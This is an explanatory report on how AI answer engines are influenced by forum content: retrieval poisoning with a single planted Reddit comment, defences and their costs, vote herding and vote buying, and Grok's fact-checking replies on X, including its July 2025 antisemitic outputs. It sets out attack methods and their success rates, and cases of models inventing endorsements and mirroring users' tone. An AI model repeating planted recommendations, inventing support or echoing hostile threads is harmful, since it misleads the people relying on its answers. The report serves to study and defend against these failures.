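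In the whole-thread test, when the agents were exposed to the planted text, Co-STORM still named the entity in 52.5% of reports, STORM in 40.6% and OmniThink in 29.7%. The snippet test that also altered three pages per topic gave 61.9%, 52.4% and 41.7%, so each agent's rate fell by 9 to 12 percentage points, even though the planted text was ten times longer. The researchers find only a modest decline, but they compare the whole-thread rates with snippet results from altering a single page per topic. Exposure also fell, most sharply for Co-STORM, and the share of all its reports naming the entity dropped from 40.9% to 18.8%. Reading more of the thread therefore reduced the problem but left much of it in place.

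The attacker's text was at the end of the page, where agents were less likely to read it because they often cut off the end of a long page. In a real thread, upvotes could move a planted comment towards the top.

The Austin example from this test is worse than the snippet version. OmniThink's normal report began with three real restaurants, Matt's El Rancho, Suerte and El Naranjo. The altered one began with Sol Azteca, "consistently highlighted by locals", and praised its tacos and house-made salsas. The two citations after that praise pointed to the websites of Suerte and Matt's El Rancho. The Reddit thread appeared further down the list, so a reader who checked those two citations would not have seen where the recommendation came from.

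### A supplement that does not exist

After the first draft became public and forum moderators described similar manipulation, the researchers ran another test on supplements and experimental compounds. They collected posts from forums such as r/Supplements and r/Peptides in which people were deciding whether to take something, and kept those about compounds with little good evidence behind them. A model rewrote the posts as 460 questions. The researchers tested only Co-STORM and gave it only snippets.

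In the planted sentence, a supposed user said they had found one compound disappointing and switched to another, which the researchers had invented. The altered text reached the agent for 99 of the 460 questions (21.5%), and 46 reports mentioned the invented compound. That is 10% of all reports and 46.5% of those for which the agent received the altered text.

The overall rate is much lower than for brunch or dating apps because the questions were so varied that no single page turned up for many of them. But once the text reached the agent, it succeeded almost as often as in the main experiment. The contrast with the earlier supplement topics is also worrying. A general question about losing weight brings up professional sources, while a question about an obscure peptide brings up Reddit users, because hardly anyone else has written about it.

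One of the sample reports turned a single planted comment into a claim about several people. It correctly gave the share of reviewers on a drug-information site who had found the real compound ineffective, but added that some had switched to the invented one. Nobody had, and the planted comment described only one person switching and was not on that site.

### Three defences

The simplest defence is to block user-generated sites. Zhang and colleagues removed the eight platforms from Co-STORM's results and had another language model score the reports from 1 to 5 for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth. The average score fell from 4.30 to 4.26. The agent did not search further to replace the missing pages, and its reports had about two fewer citations each.

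The researchers write that no defence they tried worked without lowering the quality of the answers, but the drop they measured from blocking was only 0.04. They argue more convincingly that the score mostly measures how well the underlying model writes. A report on cancelling Xfinity can be relevant and thorough without including anything that only former customers know. Nobody checked whether the advice in either set of reports worked, so it is still unclear how much blocking makes the advice worse. A fixed list of blocked sites would also miss places like Xfinity's customer forum.

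Another option is to filter out suspicious text before the agent reads it. Earlier attacks on retrieval systems often used gibberish strings of words chosen by an algorithm. A standard filter catches these by measuring perplexity, which is how hard the text is for a language model to predict. But the planted recommendations were easier to predict than genuine posts, with their typos and digressions, so this filter would discard genuine posts and keep the planted ones.

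Reversing the filter would not help much. The best of the three methods could pick the planted snippet from a pair of one planted and one genuine about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On a forum where most comments are genuine, nearly everything it flagged would be genuine too. The researchers also calculated that having a language model inspect each snippet of user content would add 7 to 11% to the number of model calls, and inspecting every snippet would add 33 to 61%. They did not measure how many planted snippets such an inspection would catch.

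The last defence is to check the finished report. The researchers compared each successfully altered report with the normal report for the same question and found them very similar, more so than two normal reports on different questions within the same topic. That comparison is a little unfair, since answers to the same question should resemble each other. But the alteration is still hard to detect this way, because adding one restaurant to a long report barely changes its style or subject.

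None of these defences involves looking up whether Sol Azteca has an address. Luo and Chen tried something close to that, accepting a brand only if it appeared in at least four of the ten retrieved pages. This caught the fake in 90% of cases but discarded 52 to 73% of the legitimate recommendations. Moving user content to the bottom of the list discarded nothing and cut the rate at which six models recommended fakes from 50.4% to 42.1%.

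A more thorough approach is to separate the retrieved pages so that no single page can influence every part of the answer. This should suit Co-STORM, where a planted claim can enter the shared knowledge base with just one citation. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026), a study of how a single fake news article affects AI forecasts, tested this approach and commercial-style filters, and found that they gave only partial protection and had major drawbacks.

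### Do newer models resist better?

The evidence is mixed on whether current models do better than GPT-4o-mini, which was small and dated by 2026. In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave ten agents a collection of 72,039 real web pages and 770 fake ones. They counted a failure when an agent saw a fake brand and endorsed it, which is close to the Cornell measure of mention given exposure.

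When the fake pages made unsupported claims in the style of a personal or community post, Claude Opus 4.8 endorsed the brand in 29.7% of exposed runs and GPT-5.6 in 33.3%. When the pages added ratings, certificates and user feedback, the rates rose to 51.6% and 46.8%. Across all ten agents, rates ranged from 27 to 69%. These attacks used fake pages rather than a single Reddit comment, so the rates can't be compared directly with Co-STORM's 50.6%, but they give no reason to think the problem was limited to GPT-4o-mini.

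*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) had more encouraging results. The researchers tested 13 models on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, using several kinds of planted page. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never endorsed the planted product, while Gemini 3 Flash had the worst result, endorsing it in 31.4% of cases. The researchers concluded that the choice of model matters most.

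Luo and Chen tested the same two models and got the opposite order. Gemini 3 Flash recommended the fake in 13.3% of cases, the lowest rate among their 12 models, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended it in 49.8%. Their models had to answer from ten stored pages, mostly in Chinese, and the fake name replaced the real brand in the top three. In the other study, the models could search again, and most of the first results were genuine. Claude often detected signs of coordination in the planted pages and answered from the rest, which it could hardly do if the real brand were missing from the top pages. This difference in setup explains Claude's results better than Gemini's. Neither table alone is a sound basis for a company to choose a "safe" model.

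The studies also disagree about whether warning the model helps. In Luo and Chen's experiment, an instruction to be cautious about unfamiliar brands made the six closed models worse, by 24 percentage points on average. Bi and colleagues found that a similar warning helped most agents, in one case cutting failures from 37.5% to 10.9%, though GPT-5.6 barely changed. Letting the model reason at length before answering also hurt in the first study and helped in the second. The most likely explanation is that Bi and colleagues' agents could look for more evidence, while a model with nothing else to read can only reason further about the planted pages. Even so, the warned agents obtained independent evidence about the fake brand in only 17% of exposed runs.

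Several agreeing sources are more dangerous than one. When Chen and colleagues planted three different sources instead of one, their success rate with Gemini 3 Flash rose from 39% to 77%. Repeating a single source made almost no difference, so the model had some defence against plain repetition, but it treated three pages by the same attacker as independent sources. Some models also invent endorsements. In Luo and Chen's experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro recommended a fake screen protector and claimed that technical communities often praised it, although the planted pages mentioned no such praise.

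### From the simulation to the live web

No published experiment has tested the Cornell attack on ChatGPT or Gemini with a real Reddit comment, and the researchers' ethical objection would apply to anyone else who tried. The nearest thing to a live test was for a consumer-rights programme on Chinese state television in March 2026. Bi and colleagues recount that investigators invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and spread fake expert reviews, rankings and testimonials online. Several chatbots then listed it among their top choices. So the method works on commercial products, but this campaign used many pages and is weak evidence of what a single comment could do.

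Exposure on the live web changes over time. GeoStorm used search results from one period, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure how long a page keeps its place. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) reports that Reddit's share of ChatGPT citations collapsed in August, while its share fell by 11% in Google's AI Overviews and by 31% in AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search. The company that collected the figures could not rule out an error in its data. If the drop was real, an attacker who had picked the best thread in July might have had to choose again.

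The experiment's largest omission is moderation. The planted text always stayed up in the simulation, but a real comment has to stay up long enough for a search engine to index it. Triedman told 404 Media that AI agents in effect hand the job of judging sources to the volunteers who moderate Reddit and edit Wikipedia. The experiment measured what happens when those volunteers miss planted text, but nobody knows how often they do.

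The simulated threads had no live audience either. On r/austinfood, some people who eat out a lot would vote down a recommendation for Sol Azteca or reply that they had never heard of the place. The agent would probably not have seen those replies in the snippet test, but it could have in the whole-thread test. The researchers added only the advertisement, so their results do not show whether one sceptical reply from a local would have kept Sol Azteca out of the report.

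## Votes and dislikes as signals of accuracy

Voting takes less effort than any other kind of crowd correction, and a popular post can collect thousands of votes. Someone in Austin who had never heard of Sol Azteca might not bother to reply to the recommendation, but could downvote it in a second. It is much harder to establish how often a disliked video or a downvoted comment is wrong.

### Why YouTube hid its dislike counts

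On 10 November 2021, YouTube started hiding the number of dislikes on every video. Viewers could still use the dislike button to adjust their own recommendations, and creators could still see their counts in private. In its announcement, YouTube said it made the change to reduce harassment, particularly "dislike attacks", in which people try to drive up the count on a creator's videos. It had tested the change earlier that year and reported that viewers who could not see the count were less likely to join an attack, and that attacks were more common on smaller channels. The announcement gave no figures for either finding. Google's *YouTube makes dislikes private, Facebook Subscriptions, more* added that hiding the count had not hurt viewership.

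The best-known attacks had little to do with accuracy. Snopes' *Does Rebecca Black's 'Friday' Have No Dislikes on YouTube?* cites the 2016 *Ghostbusters* trailer, which apparently drew a large number of dislikes because the film starred four women. The most disliked video was YouTube's own review of 2018. According to VideoNuze, users felt it had snubbed the site's home-grown creators. Neither video made factual claims that a viewer could check.

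Better evidence exists because YouTube's interface for software developers still supplied dislike counts for 34 days after they began to disappear from the site. Freimane (2024), in *Gender Bias, Feedback, and Productivity*, used those data to study trending videos in the United States and Canada. While the counts were public, women's videos had on average 43% more dislikes than men's (about 23% more per view, since they also had more views). Once the counts were hidden, dislikes on women's videos fell by 57% and the gap disappeared. The videos had hardly improved within a month, so a large part of the earlier dislikes must have depended on people seeing the count.

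Freimane argues that the visible count helped attackers coordinate, since a high number showed that an attack was under way and encouraged others to join. Dislikes fell most steeply among the most disliked videos, which fits that explanation. But hiding the count also removed an honest reason to click dislike, which was to warn the next viewer, so some of the lost dislikes were probably warnings.

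### What viewers lost

Critics objected to losing those warnings. The Prindle Institute (2021), an American ethics institute, weighed the protection of small creators against the loss of information that helped people avoid misleading or useless videos. Someone about to follow a wiring tutorial could once see that most people who had rated it disliked it. YouTube admitted that some viewers had used the dislike count to choose what to watch. People may have watched just as many videos after the change but picked worse ones, so steady viewership does little to answer the objection.

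The dislike count was a better warning for some videos than for others. A tutorial for a repair that doesn't work should attract dislikes from people who tried it, and a scam from people who lost money. But for contested claims, the count was nearly useless. *Misinformation Detection on YouTube Using Video Captions* (2021) compared videos on five subjects, including vaccines, the Moon landings and the flat Earth, and found that videos spreading misinformation and videos debunking it had similar patterns of views, likes, dislikes and comments. The likelihood ratio between the two groups was therefore close to 1. Presumably believers and sceptics were about equally quick to dislike each other's videos. The researchers used the captions to detect misinformation instead.

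An experiment with a simulated YouTube page supports this. Zhang and Ng (2024), in *Beyond dislike counts*, found that people's reactions followed their ideology more than the counts they could see. Hiding dislikes also increased negative expression, whereas Freimane found that the most negative comments became slightly milder. The two studies may disagree because trending videos are largely entertainment and lifestyle, where ideology matters less.

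Browser extensions can recover only some of the dislike data that YouTube hid. Extensions such as Return YouTube Dislike can show a real count for an older video if someone saved the count before 13 December 2021, when the developer interface stopped supplying it. For newer videos, they estimate the count by scaling up their own users' votes. People who install an extension to see dislikes are unlikely to be typical viewers, and a tutorial with 300 views may have had none of them in its audience. The old counts are also a poor baseline for new ones. *The Effect of Hiding Dislikes* (Jung, Salminen and Jansen, 2022) compared 478 videos that a news organisation published before the change with 394 from after it. Likes fell, but dislikes fell much more, so a lower dislike count after 2021 doesn't mean that viewers found a video more reliable.

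Freimane points to Steam, a video game shop, for an alternative to hiding the total. Steam charts the number of positive and negative reviews a game receives over time, so customers can see whether the complaints arrived steadily or all in one weekend. The chart would also be more useful to an answer engine than a total.

### What one false vote can do

Reddit still shows scores, which are roughly upvotes minus downvotes. People look at these scores when they vote, which makes the scores less reliable as a summary of opinion. They would be fairly good summaries if people voted without looking at them.

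The best-known experiment on this appeared in *Science* in 2013. Over five months, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor randomly assigned 101,281 comments on a news site to receive a false upvote, a false downvote or no false vote. They could not name the site for legal reasons, though Aral said it resembled Reddit. A comment with a high score may simply be good, but random assignment made the groups equally good on average, so any later difference between them had to come from the false votes.

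According to MIT News, the next person to see a falsely upvoted comment was 32% more likely than usual to upvote it. The comment's final rating was 25% higher on average, and it was 30% more likely to reach a very high rating. False downvotes attracted further downvotes, but also upvotes from people who seemed to be correcting an injustice. Taylor (2013), in a *Science* paper on social influence bias, explains that these two effects cancelled out. The false votes drew more people into voting, but Taylor and his colleagues concluded that they also changed people's opinions of the comments.

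This tendency to follow earlier votes is called herding. It appeared in comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those on economics, IT or general news, and nobody has a firm explanation for the difference.

*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) describes a similar experiment on Reddit itself, with nearly the opposite result for comments. Between September 2013 and January 2014, a program tracked 93,019 new posts and 96,486 new comments, cast random votes on about two-thirds of them, and checked the scores four days later. An upvote raised a post's final score by 11% on average, and a downvote lowered it by 5%. For comments, an upvote made no clear difference to the average final score, but a downvote cut it by 37%. These averages depend heavily on a few very popular items, since at least half of the posts finished with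 a score of 2 or less.

The two sites probably differed because they sorted comments differently. The site in the *Science* experiment sorted them by time, so a comment with an unfair downvote stayed visible and other users could correct its score. Reddit sorts by votes and, at the time, showed only the top 200 comments by default. Glenski and Weninger think one early downvote may have been enough to push a comment out of view in a long thread. A correction can disappear in the same way, and readers who don't see it can't vote it back up.

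### Why a thousand votes are not a thousand judgements

Herding makes later votes partly repeat earlier ones, so they lose value as evidence in the same way as copied replies. A standard formula from statistics shows roughly how much. If *n* votes all have the same correlation *r* with one another, then

**effective number of independent votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)**

If the correlation between votes were, for example, 0.05, which is low, a thousand votes would be worth about 20 independent ones, and so would ten thousand. Real votes are not so evenly correlated, but beyond some point a higher score mostly shows that more people saw the post. The formula also assumes that voters are judging accuracy, and even a thousand independent votes are no evidence that a comment is true if people voted for it because it was funny.

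Herding is weaker in some settings. *Culling the herd* (2016), an experiment with likes on a video-on-demand service, found less of it than earlier research had. The study tentatively suggests that herding distorts ratings less when people can learn about quality elsewhere. This is more encouraging for ratings of well-known films and appliances than for votes on a rumour about the water supply, where the post may be the only thing voters have read.

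### Buying and forging votes

Someone can get a high score on Reddit by faking only some of the votes. Tim Weninger, one of the researchers behind the Reddit experiment, told Inverse that votes there are easy to buy and that a few early fake votes can attract real ones.

Vice reported that researchers funded by Radio Free Asia made fake Reddit accounts, solving the sign-up puzzles by hand. They easily got posts to the front page of r/netsec, a computer security forum. They had less success on the much busier r/worldnews, but they could still push posts down, in one case from 70 points to 30. They advised anyone trying to suppress a post to start as soon as it appears, before it has enough points to survive.

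Reddit has added new defences since then, so the same accounts might not last long today. The difference between the two forums probably still holds, because ten fake votes matter far more in a thread with 15 real ones than in a thread with 5,000. But an engine often needs the small threads to answer an obscure question.

### Communities that reward unreliable sources

Even when votes are genuine, their meaning depends on where people cast them. *Crowdsourcing the Mitigation of disinformation and misinformation* (Corsi, Seger and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2024) examined how Reddit users voted on comments about climate change. According to Gaskell's *How Good Are Communities At Moderating Misinformation?*, the researchers narrowed 2 billion comments to about 9 million on the climate, and then to 23,300 associated with websites that a ratings list classed as low-credibility.

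Comments with less credible sources scored worse overall than comments with credible ones. The penalty was strong in r/science and r/technology, which have strict standards of evidence, but users in r/TooAfraidToAsk were more inclined to upvote unreliable and controversial material. An answer engine therefore needs the forum's name to interpret a score, because a 50 is mildly reassuring in one forum and possibly a bad sign in another. The penalty also shrank after 2020, so a rule based on older threads may not suit newer ones. The credibility ratings apply to websites rather than individual claims, and a comment may link to a dubious site to refute it.

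Bond and Garrett (2023), in *Engagement with fact-checked posts on Reddit*, came closer to measuring accuracy. They collected posts from 2016 to 2018 that linked to outside pages and had a reply linking to PolitiFact, Snopes or the Washington Post's fact-checker. Posts rated true had an average score of 3,510, and posts rated false averaged 1,770. Higher scores were therefore associated with accuracy, at least for political stories doubtful enough for someone to check. But 1,770 is a very high score, and an engine that treated popular posts as accurate would have accepted many false ones. Part of the difference may also come from people being more likely to fact-check certain popular posts. Bond and Garrett could not rule this out because Reddit doesn't readily show when people voted.

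Their figures for replies are less encouraging. Replies linking to a fact-check that confirmed the claim averaged 41.5 points, compared with 26.6 for replies linking to one that refuted it. This may only mean that true posts had more readers, and so more voters. Even so, an engine that uses scores to choose between threads would tend to miss the corrections.

### When votes track the truth

People upvote a comment because they agree with it, find it funny or helpful, or think it defends their side. A small prompt can change this mix of reasons. In an experiment on r/worldnews that Nieman Lab (2017) described, a pinned comment encouraging scepticism slowed the growth of tabloid links' scores. When the comment also encouraged downvoting, it had no significant effect.

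Votes are most useful when voters have tried the thing themselves and have no reason to prefer one answer. If 400 people upvote a comment explaining how to clear a blocked dishwasher, some of them have probably cleared one that way, though many others may have voted because it sounded sensible. Votes are much weaker evidence that a boil-water notice has ended. Residents want it to be over, few of them have called the water company, and an upvote from Tuesday stays on the post even if the company issues a new notice on Wednesday.

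For questions about opinion, a post's score can be part of the answer. An engine can fairly write that a complaint about a phone's battery was among the most upvoted in a forum for its owners, but not that most owners share the complaint, because most people who read a thread never vote.

### What reaches the answer engine

Most engines probably receive few vote counts, because scores, like dates and usernames, are easily lost before a page's text reaches the model. Reddit's licensed data could include scores, but it is unclear whether OpenAI's and Google's models receive them when writing an answer. Only the creator and YouTube can see the dislikes on a new YouTube video, so Google is the only company whose answer engine could use them across the site.

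A vote count may not be exact even when an engine has it. Reddit used to alter the displayed totals of upvotes and downvotes to confuse spammers, a practice called vote fuzzing. *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (2015) reports that Reddit later replaced these totals with a score and the percentage of upvotes, and that software could get the percentage only by requesting posts one at a time. Glenski and Weninger report that Reddit's administrators vouched for the rankings but not for the exact scores.

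Rankings matter more than vote counts because they affect even an engine that never receives the counts. Votes influence which posts people notice. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025), an audit of Reddit's r/popular page, describes a ranking that probably combines upvotes with how recent a post is and how fast comments arrive. Within a thread, votes determine which comments come first, so a heavily downvoted correction may be in the part of a long page that the engine cuts off.

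Late corrections have a similar problem. In Bond and Garrett's data, the first fact-check under a false post typically took 64 minutes to appear, so early comments had about an hour to collect votes before it. Reddit's default order helps a little because it favours a high proportion of upvotes rather than a high total, so a good late comment can still rise. An engine could also fetch the newest replies along with the top-ranked ones, which would take one more request and catch some corrections before anyone had voted on them.

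## Grok answering inside threads on X

Most answer engines retrieve a thread as one page among many, but Grok writes its answers inside the thread. Since March 2025 users have been able to tag it under a post, ask "@grok is this true?" and get a public reply. Wack and Warren (*Fact-check?*, 2026) collected 47,899 requests that used this or a few similar phrases in January and February 2026. This was a 10% random sample, which implies a total of about 8,000 requests a day. Half of Grok's answers arrived within 59 seconds. X now limits the feature to paying subscribers at busy times.

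### What Grok reads before it replies

To answer "is this true?" about a post, Grok must at least read the post. According to X's help page, Grok itself also determines whether to search public posts on X and the wider web. The page warns that Grok may get facts wrong or "miss some context".

The developer, xAI, also publishes system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's message. These include prompts for the @grok bot. But as of September 2026, xAI's page showed that the collection was last updated on 18 November 2025, and xAI has run the bot on unpublished instructions before. The published prompts may therefore not be a reliable guide to what the bot does now.

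*Don't Change My View* (2025), a study of ideological bias, reproduces a prompt for Grok's separate chat assistant. The prompt states that Grok 4 can analyse X profiles, posts and their links, and instructs it to search for sources that represent all parties on controversial questions. A less reliable third-party copy of a chat assistant prompt, from Jiangren, lists tools for fetching whole threads and viewing images and videos. The bot that answers in threads may have the same tools, but neither source establishes this.

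It is also unclear whether Grok sees every reply under a post or only the posts leading to the question. In Wack and Warren's data, only 15.5% of the questioned posts still online were themselves replies, so most people were asking directly under an original post. If Grok sees only the posts leading to the question, it usually sees no replies from other users unless it searches for them.

### The antisemitic replies of July 2025

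On 8 July 2025 Grok began posting antisemitic replies. Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon's Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) describes it calling itself "MechaHitler" and pushing conspiracy theories about Jewish people. xAI apologised four days later. It blamed an update to the code around the bot, active for 16 hours, which had made Grok susceptible to X users' posts, including those with extremist views.

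xAI's statement named the instructions it held responsible. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply, and a third to answer like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to reinforce whatever leanings users had already shown, including hate speech earlier in the same thread, when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

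This shows that earlier posts in a thread reached the model and could change what it wrote, but not that reading them was enough to cause the replies. Grok was also instructed to match the post's tone, and the instruction about giving offence could have had some effect even in an empty thread. xAI said it had found the lines responsible by experiment but did not publish the results, so outsiders can't tell how much each line contributed. The company also had an interest in an explanation that didn't blame the underlying model. Simon Willison, who blogs about language models, noticed that the line about political correctness was missing from the history of xAI's published prompts.

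Two other faults from the same month came from search instead, and could occur outside a thread. In a statement that Willison quotes, xAI said that when someone asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet and picked up the viral "MechaHitler" meme, and that when someone asked what it thought about a topic, it looked up what xAI or the company's founder, Elon Musk, had said. The surname case shows how a scandal can lead to further bad answers, since Grok's own replies had become the meme that it later found and repeated.

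The July statement is also more about attitudes than facts. A bot that copies the anger in a thread won't necessarily accept the thread's claims about where someone filmed a video. Still, some mirroring seems to be normal for Grok. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, observed that Grok almost always mimics the tone and language of the person asking.

### Agreement with fact-checkers and Community Notes

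Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and to Perplexity's similar bot on X between February and September 2025. For a small sample of posts, they compared the bots' verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers. Wack and Warren report the results of a later version of the paper, which used a larger sample and three hired fact-checkers. They also compared Grok's verdicts with those of another Perplexity model that searches the web, and linked the questioned posts to X's public data on Community Notes.

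| Compared with Grok's verdicts | Sample | Agreement | Fact-checkers with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers, February 2026 version (Renault and colleagues) | 100 posts | 54.5% | 64.0% |
| Fact-checkers, September 2026 version (in Wack and Warren) | 188 posts | 57.9% | 59.3% |
| Perplexity's search model (Wack and Warren) | 355 true or false verdicts | 82% | |
| Displayed Community Notes (worked out from Wack and Warren) | about 800 posts | about 80% | |

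Much of the gap between the top and bottom halves of the table probably comes from how the studies counted agreement. Renault and colleagues found that when both bots rated a post, they agreed 52.6% of the time and directly contradicted each other 13.6% of the time. The remaining third were milder disagreements. Without those, the bots agreed at most 79% of the time, close to the 82% that Wack and Warren found using only clear verdicts. The fact-checkers presumably had a middle option too, so some of their disagreement with Grok will be about how true a partly true claim is.

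The fact-checkers' own disagreements also limit how well any system could score on this test. This doesn't mean Grok is as good as a fact-checker, because professionals may disagree about borderline posts while Grok gets clear ones wrong, and a single percentage doesn't distinguish between these cases.

Wack and Warren report that 7.0% of the posts Grok judged false carried a displayed Community Note, against 1.6% of those it judged true. That comes to roughly 650 and 160 posts, so Grok judged about four in five of the noted posts false. Of the notes on posts Grok judged true, 37.4% concerned framing, missing context or minor details and did not dispute the central claim. Excluding those, Grok directly contradicted the note on perhaps one in eight noted posts.

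Grok seldom had the chance to copy these notes. Of the 968 posts that users asked Grok about and that eventually displayed a note, only 55 were showing one before the first question. The note writers may have read Grok's reply, though, so the notes and replies are not fully independent. Only 3.3% of all the posts users asked about had a displayed note, so high agreement on those posts is weak evidence of agreement on the rest, which may include many claims that are harder to check.

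Most of Grok's answers also don't identify their sources. In the same data, 30.4% of answers named a source or gave a link, 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest cited nothing. A reader who sees "reports indicate" can't tell whether those reports came from a news agency or from replies in the same thread.

### One fake airport and 312 answers

DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) shows what these averages can hide. DFRLab, which studies disinformation, followed an AI-generated video that supposedly showed Tel Aviv's airport destroyed and reached over 6.8 million views in June 2025. The uploader insisted it was real, dared people to check with Grok and tagged the bot himself. Grok contradicted him, but other users kept asking, and Grok answered 312 times.

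Before a Community Note appeared under the video, 31% of Grok's answers confirmed that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Some answers placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. Some cited "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport" as text in the footage, although the only text there was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

The community note was visible by 2:39 p.m., and Grok began citing it at 2:40. Grok cited it 67 times, always to say that the video was not authentic, though some later answers still treated the footage as real. This is the best evidence that crowd corrections improve Grok's answers, but it comes from one post and a correction that had already passed X's rating system.

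Before the note appeared, Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute. The replies under the post could hardly have changed in that time, so loud repliers probably didn't cause the errors. More likely explanations are randomness in how the model generates text, small differences in the questions, or different search results.

Reputable sources didn't always help either. Asked about another fake video, of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, Grok relied on reporting by CBS News, Newsweek and CNN and concluded that the footage appeared real. The reporting was accurate but could not show that the clip was authentic. Grok did better with a recycled April Fools' joke that an Iranian general was an Israeli asset and safe in Israel. In more than 170 answers, it consistently said it could not verify the claim.

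### Whether the corrections arrive in time

The airport case makes Community Notes look faster than they usually are, because its note appeared while people were still asking Grok. In Wack and Warren's data, the typical displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) covers 169,137 exchanges from the bot's first three months. For 85.7% of the posts that eventually received a public note, someone had called on Grok before the note was visible.

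So the fast corrections that might justify reading the thread would mostly have to come from ordinary replies. A useful reply might link to the original clip or include a resident's photograph showing that an airport is still standing. But none of these studies recorded whether such a reply was already in the thread when Grok answered, or whether Grok used it. Original footage would also settle only a small share of questions. About 5% of those Grok answered in early 2026 were about whether an image or video was authentic, while 89.8% were about a stated fact.

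Corrections posted by users can themselves be wrong. After the strike on a girls' school in Minab on the first day of the 2026 war in Iran, videos and photographs of the school spread widely, and several posts claimed that they came from earlier attacks in Afghanistan or Pakistan. Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking service, traced key footage to Minab. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that Grok repeatedly cited those findings and had mentioned Factnameh 560 times in 17 languages by 8 April.

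ASL19, the organisation behind Factnameh, counted only the replies that named its own service, so its total can't show how often Grok was right about the war. It accepts that Grok sometimes missed manipulated material, and in March RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* described the bot adding to the confusion. "This is old footage from Pakistan" is exactly the kind of comment that would make a thread worth reading, but in the Minab case it was false, so Grok could use such a comment as a tip but not as proof.

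### Who frames the question

The main argument against reading threads is that the people who post most will shape Grok's answers, and Grok will present their view as a neutral verdict. How people use Grok gives some reason for concern. In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues analysed 41,735 interactions from August to November 2025 and found that requests for fact-checks were more common deep in a conversation, where an argument may already be under way. Some users wanted Grok to settle a dispute, while others wanted it to help them win.

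Many of the questions aren't sincere, either. Wack and Warren used a language model to sort the requests, and it classed 24.4% as rhetorical or containing no question. Other researchers' estimates of joking requests are much lower. Lead Stories' *Prebunk* (September 2026) described a self-declared parody account that posted fake New York Post headlines and asked Grok whether the stories were real, to bait the bot. An engine that treated such a question as honest doubt would misread the thread.

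Grok doesn't just give askers the answer they seem to expect. Someone who asks "is this true?" usually has doubts, but in early 2026 Grok judged 51.4% of posts true in the cases where it gave a clear verdict. Its users' politics don't determine the verdicts either. Renault and colleagues found that people who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, yet Grok more often rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate. These findings are averages, and a few hundred hostile threads could sway Grok without changing the averages noticeably. They also concern the people who asked, who may not be the most vocal people in the thread.

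There is one hint that answering in threads lowers Grok's accuracy. In the February version of their paper, Renault and colleagues found that Grok agreed with fact-checkers more often when they used it through the developer interface than when it replied on X. The thread may explain the difference, but so may the bot's instructions or a different underlying model. None of these studies ran a fair test, which would ask the bot the same question under copies of one post with supportive replies, hostile replies or no replies.

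A wrong answer usually reaches few people. Half of the replies in Mei and colleagues' data had 20 views or fewer after 48 hours. But the person who asked reads it, and in a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks shifted beliefs roughly as much as professional ones do.

Grok may also be weakening Community Notes, the corrections that helped it most. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who projected the earlier trend in Community Notes activity past the bot's launch. In the three months after launch, requests for notes, contributors, new notes and ratings all fell below that projection. Other changes at X could explain some of the fall, and Bobek and colleagues found no sign that posts with more questions to Grok were less likely to get a public note. But if people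 who would once have written or rated a note now tag Grok instead, notes on fakes like the airport may take longer to appear, and Grok's answers about them may stay wrong for longer.

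## How X chooses which Community Notes to show, and how accurate they are

X showed the note that helped Grok recognise the fake airport video after contributors rated it and a formula found enough agreement among people who usually disagree. No editor at X decided that the note was true. Researchers have mostly found such notes accurate, but their best evidence is about notes on vaccines, and people who usually disagree can still agree on a mistake.

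### From request to display

Users who find a post misleading can request a note, but only registered contributors can write one. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), registering requires at least six months of activity on X, a verified phone number and a clean record under X's rules. New contributors start by rating other people's notes and can write their own once enough of their ratings have matched those notes' eventual outcomes.

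Contributors choose which posts to write notes on, and their choices differ from the posts on which other users request notes. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) cites research in which contributors more often wrote notes on posts by Republicans, while requests disproportionately concerned posts by Democrats.

AI systems have also been able to write notes since July 2025, though people still rate them. Contributors rate a note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which the algorithm records as 1, 0.5 and 0. They can find notes to rate while browsing, through notifications, or in a feed of notes that need ratings.

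X recalculates the scores every hour from a table of about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters, according to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026). A note that passes waits briefly in a preview state before the public sees it. Its status can still change until X locks it two weeks after the note was written.

### The formula and a worked example

The core of the algorithm predicts how each contributor will rate each note:

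**predicted rating = global average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)**

The global average reflects how readily contributors in general call notes helpful, and a rater's leniency is how much more or less readily that person does so. Viewpoints are positive or negative numbers. If a rater's and a note's viewpoints have the same sign, their product is positive and the formula predicts a higher rating. The algorithm infers viewpoints from which contributors have rated the same notes alike. The main division it finds is typically political, although X doesn't ask contributors about their politics.

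The algorithm chooses all these numbers so that its predictions come close to the real ratings. The note's helpfulness term then has to reach 0.40 for X to show the note.

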